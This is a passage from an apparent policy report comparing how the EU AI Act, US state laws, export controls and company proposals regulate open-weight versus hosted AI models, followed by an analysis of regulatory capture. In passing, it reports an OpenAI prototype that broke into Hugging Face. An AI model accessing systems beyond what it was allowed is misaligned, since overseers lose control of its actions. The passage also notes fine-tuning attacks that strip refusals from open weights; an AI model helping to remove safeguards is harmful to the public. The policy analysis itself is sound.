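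Anthropic would let a government agency act if an assessment found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with active safeguards. This is a standard of equal remaining risk, under which a hosted model could pass and an equally capable open-weight model could fail, as in the example of the three companies.

Anthropic also suggests holding "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". Under this clause, no developer may suffer a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its model's dangerous abilities or evaluation record. An agency therefore couldn't reject a model just because its weights were public. But if an evaluator found that attackers could easily remove the safeguards, the agency could act on that finding as part of the evaluation record, even if open-weight models fared worse than hosted ones as a result.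 The clause is only one of several options that Anthropic offers governments for preventing abuse of power, so a legislature could adopt the others without it.

The proposed penalties would affect the two kinds of developer very differently. In extreme cases, the agency could require a company to restrict access to a model it had already released. Anthropic did this within hours when it withdrew Fable and Mythos, but an open-weight developer can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

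The agency could also bar a developer from releasing any more covered models until it had corrected a violation. Read literally, this could stop an open-weight developer from ever releasing another covered model, even as a hosted service, because it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic doesn't explain whether taking down the file would be enough to correct the violation.

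In another respect, the framework may be too lenient on open weights. It calls for a published report when a developer releases a significantly more capable model, a broader risk report at least every six months, and regular reviews by an independent evaluator. But it doesn't clearly require the evaluator to finish before each release, so a company could publish a model's weights and receive a damning review months later. Amodei's essay calls for regulators to block or reverse the release of models that fail, and his July post asks for tests before release. Regulators could block the release of an open-weight model but couldn't reverse it, so a law based on the framework would need to say when the review must be finished.

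A fine is one of the few remedies that would still work after an open release. It can't undo the harm, but it might deter other developers. Anthropic wants penalties to grow with a company's global revenue, and its summary of the proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents this as part of a power to block or deter dangerous releases. A developer that earns little from a free model would face a smaller fine than a rich competitor. This spreads the burden fairly, but it weakens the deterrent for developers whose models the regulator can least control after release.

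Some smaller provisions are also worded for hosted models. Risk reports must cover every model that the developer "serves externally", which might leave out a model that it published but doesn't serve. Developers must report unauthorised and malicious changes to a model's weights, but a permissive licence arguably authorises anyone to change them. The rule on weakened safeguards works well for open release, however. A developer must publish a new report if it deploys a model with much weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability, which should cover a company that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later.

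In October a leaked draft bill put parts of the framework into legal language. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said its aim was to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Like the framework, the draft combined ability and safeguards, but the government would have had to persuade a court (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger also had to be imminent. This requirement would suit a hosted model better than an open one, since an open model's danger may become imminent only after it is too late to stop it.

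### OpenAI's Blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company calls a blueprint for a federal framework, appeared eight days before Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI wants developers to evaluate severe risks, adopt appropriate safeguards, publish their safety frameworks and submit to annual audits. It also wants risk assessments to reflect each model's "deployment context". An open release could count as one, but the document doesn't mention open weights.

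OpenAI would require developers to protect only "unreleased" weights against outside attackers and dishonest employees. Anthropic's security requirement has no such limit, and Anthropic writes that a model isn't safe "if it can be stolen or quietly copied". OpenAI's wording avoids the conflict between guarding weights and publishing them, and it treats open-weight and closed-model developers alike, since both would have to guard the models they haven't published.

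The limit also means that the developer of a very dangerous model must protect its weights from thieves until release and can then give them to anybody. This would make sense if another rule ensured that only sufficiently safe models were released, but OpenAI's central proposal doesn't ensure this.

Under that proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

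These rules are the same for everyone, and open-weight developers would find them easy to follow. They impose nearly equal duties but don't guarantee that the remaining risk is equal. Suppose CAISI found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway. Public criticism might persuade the company to add a filter to a hosted model the following week, but it would come too late to change the published copy of an open-weight model.

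A missed deadline has the same unequal effect, because only a hosted model's developer could still use late results to make the released model safer. A legislature that wanted both kinds of model to be equally safe could keep the deadline for hosted models and require open-weight developers to wait for the results before release. That rule would be asymmetric, and CAISI's delays would hold up open-weight developers longer.

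The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although several of the proposed duties depend on it. The institute thinks liability for severe harm would give the other duties real consequences, but OpenAI states liability only as a general principle.

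Liability would be harder to apply fairly to open weights than OpenAI's brief wording suggests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent for deciding whether a company is negligent if someone uses its open-weight model in a large attack. A court could judge the developer on decisions it controlled by asking whether it tested for hostile fine-tuning and published despite a bad result. Making the developer pay for everything others later do with the model would be much closer to a ban, especially for a small company that can't get insurance.

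OpenAI proposes as-deployed assessment for the government's own use of AI. Its proposal would forbid federal agencies from running frontier systems on government machines without a recognised safety evaluation. Evaluators would judge each system with its safeguards and controls, "rather than the underlying model in isolation".

The test is sensible for an agency that wants to know whether the system on its own network is safe, because the agency controls that network even if the weights are public. It could put an open-weight model behind strict filters, limit who may use it and log every request. The model might then pass, although the same weights would be dangerous in a criminal's hands. Passing would therefore be no evidence that publishing the weights was safe.

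The test could still favour hosted models in practice. A hosted service sold to 20 agencies might need only one evaluation if they all use the same safeguards, while 20 agencies running the same open-weight model with different filters might need 20 evaluations. The hosted model's developer also has a commercial reason to arrange and pay for the evaluation, whereas the developer of a free model may earn nothing from government use. The government could reduce this disadvantage by evaluating a standard set of safeguards for each widely used open-weight model and letting every agency install it.

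## How laws and proposals treat the two kinds of model

The laws now in force do not consistently favour either kind of model. The European Union excuses many open-weight developers from paperwork it requires of others. American export controls have not restricted published weights, but they have shut off two hosted models worldwide. Only the operator of a server can fully carry out some other duties, such as recalling a dangerous model. Nearly all these rules are hard to apply to foreign developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

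### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a category that covers most large models that can generate text, images or video. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider of such a model doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

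Many open-weight models don't qualify, because the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the provider can't charge for it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, since large companies need a separate agreement.

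The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of all such models, whatever the licence, must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

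Computing power is an imperfect guide here. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model on which it built R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold, although R1 was strong enough for OpenAI to use it as a baseline for gpt-oss. Unless the Commission designated R1, DeepSeek would have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary.

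The Act's duties for providers also do not apply to most people who alter a model. The Commission treats them as providers only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. Somebody who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the result therefore has none of these duties, though other laws may apply. This spares thousands of harmless hobbyists, but it leaves the original developer as the only party the Act requires to consider the altered copy.

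### What the EU code asks after release

Providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A provider that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Most of the code's main requirements apply before release. A signatory may put a model on the market only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables the safeguards. Those safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. The risk assessment must generally cover versions of the model with few or no safeguards. The same requirements apply to every signatory, but they are much harder to meet with refusal training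 alone if the model's weights will be public.

Signatories must monitor a model after release. The code's examples include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and social media for signs of misuse. An open-weight developer can do all of this without access to private copies. Signatories must also monitor any service they run themselves. If Moonshot signed, it would have to monitor its own Kimi service, but not every copy of Kimi on other people's machines.

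Signatories must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. But an open-weight developer may also have an unpublished version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it would have to let some evaluators use that too.

A company's deadline for reporting a serious incident starts when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must look for incidents in police reports, the press and research papers. A developer without server logs can meet these deadlines, but it may learn of an incident, and so have to report it, months later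 than a company that saw the misuse happen.

The code's recall requirement fits open-weight models badly. If a model's risks become unacceptable, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". An open-weight developer can only take down the file and change the licence for future users, and a new licence generally doesn't cancel rights that people received under the old one. The code doesn't specify what else such a developer should do. A sensible reading is that the developer must be more certain before release that the risks are acceptable, because it can do so little afterwards.

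In other respects, the code is more lenient toward open-weight models. Developers must guard a model against theft only until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt from this duty, as they are in METR's template.

### Enforcement in Europe

The EU gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the AI Office can now demand documents, test models, require safeguards, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

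The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (*当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, 2026). The Commission hasn't published the full list. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is a small team for testing dozens of models, let alone altered versions of them.

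Huxiu also points to a gap that matters more for hosted models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's prototype was at that stage when it broke into Hugging Face. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal research may therefore have fewer obligations than one that publishes a weaker model. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

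The Act applies to foreign developers, since the Commission counts a download as putting a model on the EU market, but making them comply is harder. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software, so Alibaba has something to lose in Europe. A laboratory with no European customers or assets could ignore a fine, while Europeans went on downloading its models from third-party sites. The EU could still put pressure on the companies that host or sell those models in Europe.

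### Export rules that exempted open weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of some closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the rule's broad exclusion for models whose weights are public. A company might therefore need a licence to send a covered model's weights abroad, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

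The exclusion followed an older principle of American export law, which generally doesn't control technology that is already public. The principle makes sense for a physics textbook, because restricting one buyer achieves nothing if everyone else can read it. But it also lets the developer of a dangerous model avoid export controls by publishing the weights, which makes the danger permanent.

Two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, received the opposite treatment in June 2026. A government order treated access to them as an export that needed a licence, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, describes the order as unprecedented. Lawyers have since debated whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export.

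China is also considering export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list, published in October, of 23 AI technologies that would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If the final list keeps those terms, both countries will have written export rules that are less strict for published weights.

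### The lesson of SB 1047

California nearly adopted a much stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it focused on the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

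Under the shutdown duty in the final bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a model, and stopping the model and modified versions of it that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could have complied by closing its own service, with no effect on private copies. Many open-weight developers thought the duty would oblige them to disable every downloaded copy, but the final wording did not require that. The duty would therefore have provided little protection where open weights were concerned.

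The clauses on modified copies were a more serious problem for open release. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the original nor its "derivatives" would cause catastrophic harm. Derivatives included copies that somebody else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 calculations. If the fine-tuning exceeded that level and cost more than $10 million, the person doing it became responsible for a new model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation and money, so the original developer would have had to plan for others doing it.

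That is close to what OpenAI did voluntarily for gpt-oss. The rule is defensible, since only the original developer can decide whether to publish. But under "reasonable care", a court would have had to decide, after a disaster, how much tampering the developer should have expected. A large company could tolerate this uncertainty more easily than a university could.

### State laws in force or about to be

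California replaced the vetoed bill with Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties. Smaller developers have to publish a simpler transparency report, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly.

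An open-weight developer can carry out nearly all of these duties. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists what a large developer's framework must cover, including outside assessment of catastrophic risks, responses to incidents, and risks from using the model inside the company. The developer must also protect "unreleased model weights", but this duty doesn't prevent it from publishing them later. The transparency report is due before or when the developer makes a new model available to a third party, so the requirement covers downloads as well as hosted services.

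Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. An open-weight developer can therefore avoid making promises it can't keep by leaving out monitoring and recall. California can punish a company for breaking its framework but has much less power over one that wrote a weak framework. The law's duties are fairer to open-weight developers than those in SB 1047, but the law does less to limit the danger from any model.

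Incident reporting is the one duty that open release makes harder. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If criminals use an altered copy of a model in January and its developer learns of this from a newspaper in March, the developer can still report on time, but the state will learn nothing from the report that the newspaper hadn't already published. One category of reportable incident, unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to injury or death, may not cover open-weight models at all, because their licences usually permit changes. Catastrophic harm is reportable whether or not the changes were authorised.

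New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will help when a company detects misuse itself, but it makes little difference for private copies, where discovering misuse takes longer than reporting it.

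Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Huxiu adds that the law covers the development of models as well as their deployment, which narrows the gap in coverage for models that a company uses only internally. Audits suit both open and closed developers, because an auditor can inspect a developer's tests and decisions whether or not it releases the weights. But an annual audit may come months after an open release, when a bad finding can affect only the next model.

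None of these three laws requires a developer to monitor every user or recall every copy, and none forbids open release. They come closest to the standard of equal duties. They put no matching duties on outside hosts that run another developer's model, although those hosts have the logs that the developer lacks.

### The federal position

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. An executive order in early June 2026 set up the voluntary review of new models, and MacCarthy wrote in August that the review apparently excluded open-weight models. If so, Meta and Reflection can publish American models without government review, while developers of closed models face a review that the threat of export controls makes hard to refuse. The exclusion is hard to confirm because, as Conner (2026) noted in October in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration hadn't released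 its framework and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

On 29 September, companies signed a second set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, and a developer can form a safety team and hire an auditor whether or not it hosts its models. The accord is voluntary, though, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

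Several proposals are before Congress, but none has passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Developers of open and closed models could both take such a test, but how it treated open weights would depend on whether officials tested altered copies.

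Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

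The lack of a licence would matter most for open releases, where the evaluation may be the last useful check. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that, under OpenAI's Blueprint, state laws could be overridden before the federal rules replacing them can work.

In a report on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting models based on where they come from rather than whether their weights are public. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises their concern that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models, which would take years to remove. The chairs recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead.

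The government could enforce such a rule fairly easily, because contractors have to follow its terms and it can regulate infrastructure operators. The rule would do little about deliberate misuse, because it wouldn't cover criminals who want help with an attack. It might reduce other risks, such as hidden flaws. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that Chinese models are easier to hijack than American ones in independent testing, and that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. These are reasons to examine individual models before installing them, including American models, which could also fail.

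### Who escapes

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who or what largely escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Open-source models below the systemic-risk level, in part; people who alter models cheaply; in practice, developers with no business in Europe |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Rescinded | All published weights |
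| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Everyone |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Smaller developers, from the heavier duties; outside hosts |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Smaller developers |
| Federal review before release | Voluntary and unpublished | Apparently all open-weight models |
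| September accord | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December | Companies that have not joined |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Models whose danger the government can't prove is imminent |

Foreign developers can escape American laws in several ways. A Chinese company that gives its weights away may earn too little to cross a law's revenue threshold. If it does cross the threshold, a state attorney general has few ways to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. Most importantly, the company decides in China whether to publish, and the weights may be on thousands of computers by the time an American official can act.

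As a result, Meta has to write a framework and report on Muse Spark Open, and will soon have to hire an auditor, while Moonshot can publish a comparable model without doing any of this. An American start-up can build on either model. Stricter American rules on open release would widen the imbalance between the two developers unless China adopted similar rules or the American ones also applied to hosts and users.

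### Designs meant to fit both kinds

Worst-case testing before release, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is arguably the approach that treats open and closed models most equally, and the EU code already comes close to requiring it. But such tests only measure what attackers can do at the time of release. A year later, attackers may have better training methods, cheaper chips and a search tool that supplies what the model lacks. A safety margin helps, but nobody knows how large it should be, and a very cautious regulator could block models that would never have hurt anyone.

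In the United States, requiring developers to pass such a test before publishing also raises a free speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include constitutional protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required such protections for films. Censors had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing system with the same protections would limit political abuse. It would also require officials to prove that a model is dangerous before anybody outside the company has used it.

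Under tiered release, the developer starts with a hosted service, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem appears. The EU code lists this among its examples of safeguards. Tiered release would suit a model that seems safe but has unfamiliar abilities. But most of the benefits of open weights come with publication, and the small firms that value them most would wait longest. A Just Security article made a similar objection to export controls on open models, arguing that the controls would force developers to check who was downloading the models, "destroying the core of open access". Weights shared with researchers can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

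A law could place monitoring duties on hosts, the companies that run models for customers, because they are able to monitor use. It could require any company that sells access to a very capable model to check its customers' identity, filter dangerous requests, keep logs and warn other hosts about people it bans. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. The duties would apply equally to Anthropic running Claude and to Together AI running Kimi, and they would cover foreign models whose developers ignore American law. They would also stop hosts from saving money by monitoring less than their competitors.

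If hosts monitored their customers, skilled attackers would run their own copies or use a host abroad. The remaining customers would be mostly honest people, who would lose some privacy and pay for the monitoring. This is a strong objection to relying on hosts alone to prevent misuse of the most dangerous models. It is weaker for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and for fraud and other crimes whose perpetrators often lack the skill to avoid monitoring.

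The government could be stricter and make hosts liable for the models they carry. According to Lawfare, officials have discussed this for Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". But a host that is liable for anything a customer does would probably drop the model rather than monitor how people use it. If the host were liable only for failing to take specified precautions, it would have a reason to keep the model and monitor its use.

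The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal risk under antitrust law if they met certain conditions. That law can make competitors reluctant to cooperate, and leading laboratories want permission to work together against theft, distillation and other security threats. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of turning to Chinese ones.

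This is the only design here that encourages open release, and the evaluation condition keeps it from being reckless. But if a laboratory would lose its legal protection by missing a scheduled release, both it and its evaluator would have reason to resolve doubts in favour of publishing, which they could not reverse. A legislature could reduce this pressure by letting a company skip a release without penalty when the evaluator finds a serious danger. The proposal is also a questionable remedy for a market that already has few leading suppliers, because it would give the largest companies more room to coordinate.

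By limiting exports of advanced processors, memory and networking equipment, the United States can make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models, whether open or closed. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls delay China's progress and raise its costs. The controls also take effect before the weights exist, when a government still has some influence over a foreign developer. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

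Chinese developers have kept improving despite the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to more efficient algorithms and designs, and cites DeepSeek's competitive open-weight models as evidence that laboratories can adapt to a shortage of chips. Just Security concludes that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world. A limit on chips also slows a laboratory that tests its models carefully as much as one that doesn't, and gives neither a reason to add safeguards.

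## Who gains from each position

Almost any rule for open-weight models would help some companies and hurt others. Closed-model developers compete with open-weight models, while chipmakers and cloud companies earn money from them, and both sides advise governments on the rules. Critics accuse closed-model developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the firms it regulates.

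### How a company can profit from being regulated

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or suppress a substitute product, which companies can't easily do themselves. The few firms that gain from such a rule have good reason to lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. An open-weight model is a substitute for a hosted one, so closed-model developers have this kind of interest in rules that restrict open-weight models.

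Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that also costs it money. If the rule costs competitors more, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can then raise its own prices. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

Suppose a company sells 100 units of some service at $10 each and each unit costs $6 to supply, for a profit of $400. A new safety rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to its competitors'. If the company can now charge $11.50 and still sell 95 units, its profit becomes:

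95 × ($11.50 − $7) = $427.50

The company gains from a rule that it also has to obey. But if it could charge only $10.80, its profit would fall to $361, so the gain depends on how much the rule weakens competition. A rule on new open-weight releases might weaken competition only slowly, because customers could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the US government, added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers never had to defend it in public. The bootleggers' gain doesn't mean the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. A company can also be both Baptist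 and bootlegger if it sincerely fears biological weapons and gains customers from a rule meant to prevent them.

### What closed-model developers could lose

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the documents for the sale show what a closed-model developer has at stake. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). In the June quarter, the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

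Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its bills. Lorica estimates the company's computing and infrastructure agreements at close to $800 billion over several years, and many of them are hard to cancel. But 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that about 83 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales were billed by usage. Most of its customers can therefore cut back or switch to a cheaper model without breaking a contract.

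According to Tencent News, the price businesses actually paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by early October. Anthropic priced its Opus 5.5 model 20 per cent below the previous version. Open weights were only one cause of the fall, because OpenAI had also returned to the business market with GPT-6 at half its former price. If the $0.68 is an average across all models, it would also fall whenever customers moved to cheaper ones, even if no company cut its prices.

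So far, cheaper models have limited what Anthropic can charge without stopping its growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its revenue rose another 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 43.8 per cent of the American businesses it tracks pay for Anthropic's models and 39.8 per cent for OpenAI's, according to figures quoted by Tencent News. Large companies switch slowly because they must repeat security reviews and rebuild their workflows. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) therefore argues that open-weight models have narrowed the gap on tests but have not matched the support and integration that keep large customers.

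Anthropic still warns investors about cheaper competitors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* lists commoditisation first among the risks in the company's prospectus, meaning that customers may come to see competing models as interchangeable and choose on price. The prospectus also warns that distillation could let competitors launch products at lower cost, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). These warnings show that Anthropic regards cheap competitors as a commercial threat, but not how much business it expects to lose, because a company has to tell investors about remote dangers as well as likely ones.

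### Who earns money from open weights

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gains when more companies run their own models, because each needs chips. It can afford to publish strong models at little or no charge. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that this could make basic models cheaper and put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Nvidia also sells chips to closed-model developers but has no reason to want a few of them to control the market.

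Moonshot publishes its weights for commercial reasons too. Few companies can afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 themselves, so the free download works partly as advertising. Moonshot negotiates with cloud companies for a share of their revenue from hosting the model, up to 30 per cent according to Tencent News. Amazon's cloud began to offer K3 on 18 September, alongside Claude. In the longer term, Chinese models could become the standard if a generation of programmers builds on them. Masnick compares this to the success of Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet came to run on.

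Amazon earns money whichever model its customers pick. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. They are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, as Fried (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Anthropic owes the three at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Amazon also recorded a paper gain of $53 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter. A rule that removed K3 from Amazon's cloud would cost the company some sales but might raise the value of those shares.

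Companies that build products on models gain in a simpler way, because models are one of their main costs. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot together once accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and they compete with its own tool, Claude Code. A good open-weight model makes them less dependent on a competitor. Venture capital firms gain too when the start-ups they fund pay less for AI.

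| Company or group | How hosted models earn it money | How open weights earn or save it money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and usage fees | No direct income |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and usage fees | Wider use of its technology through gpt-oss |
| Google | Gemini, and cloud sales of Claude | Cloud hosting, and wider use of Gemma |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Cloud sales, computing contracts and shares in developers | Cloud hosting |
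| Nvidia | Chips for a few very large buyers | Chips for many more buyers |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and API access | A share of cloud companies' income |
| Application makers | Products built on strong models | Lower costs and a wider choice of suppliers |

### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. These totals cover everything from taxes to data centres, so they don't show how much each company spent on rules for open weights.

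More money goes into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and controls on chip exports. Both groups focus mainly on AI regulation in general, so their spending is only indirect evidence about open weights.

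There is still little evidence that closed-model developers lobbied for a ban on open weights. The main evidence is an unnamed source's claim to Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed one every few months. Anthropic lobbied for its own draft bill, but that bill would have set a high bar for blocking any model.

### The charge of capture and the reply

In October 2025, well before the argument over Kimi K3, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would harm start-ups. In July 2026 he extended the charge to the other leading closed labs. Axios added that such companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, whatever their reasons for asking for it.

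Masnick focuses on distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. He thinks this is much the same as a model learning from books, and that neither is theft. Like other critics, he thinks Anthropic's settlement over pirated books leaves it in a poor position to complain. He also doubts the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, because Fable had been available for such a short time.

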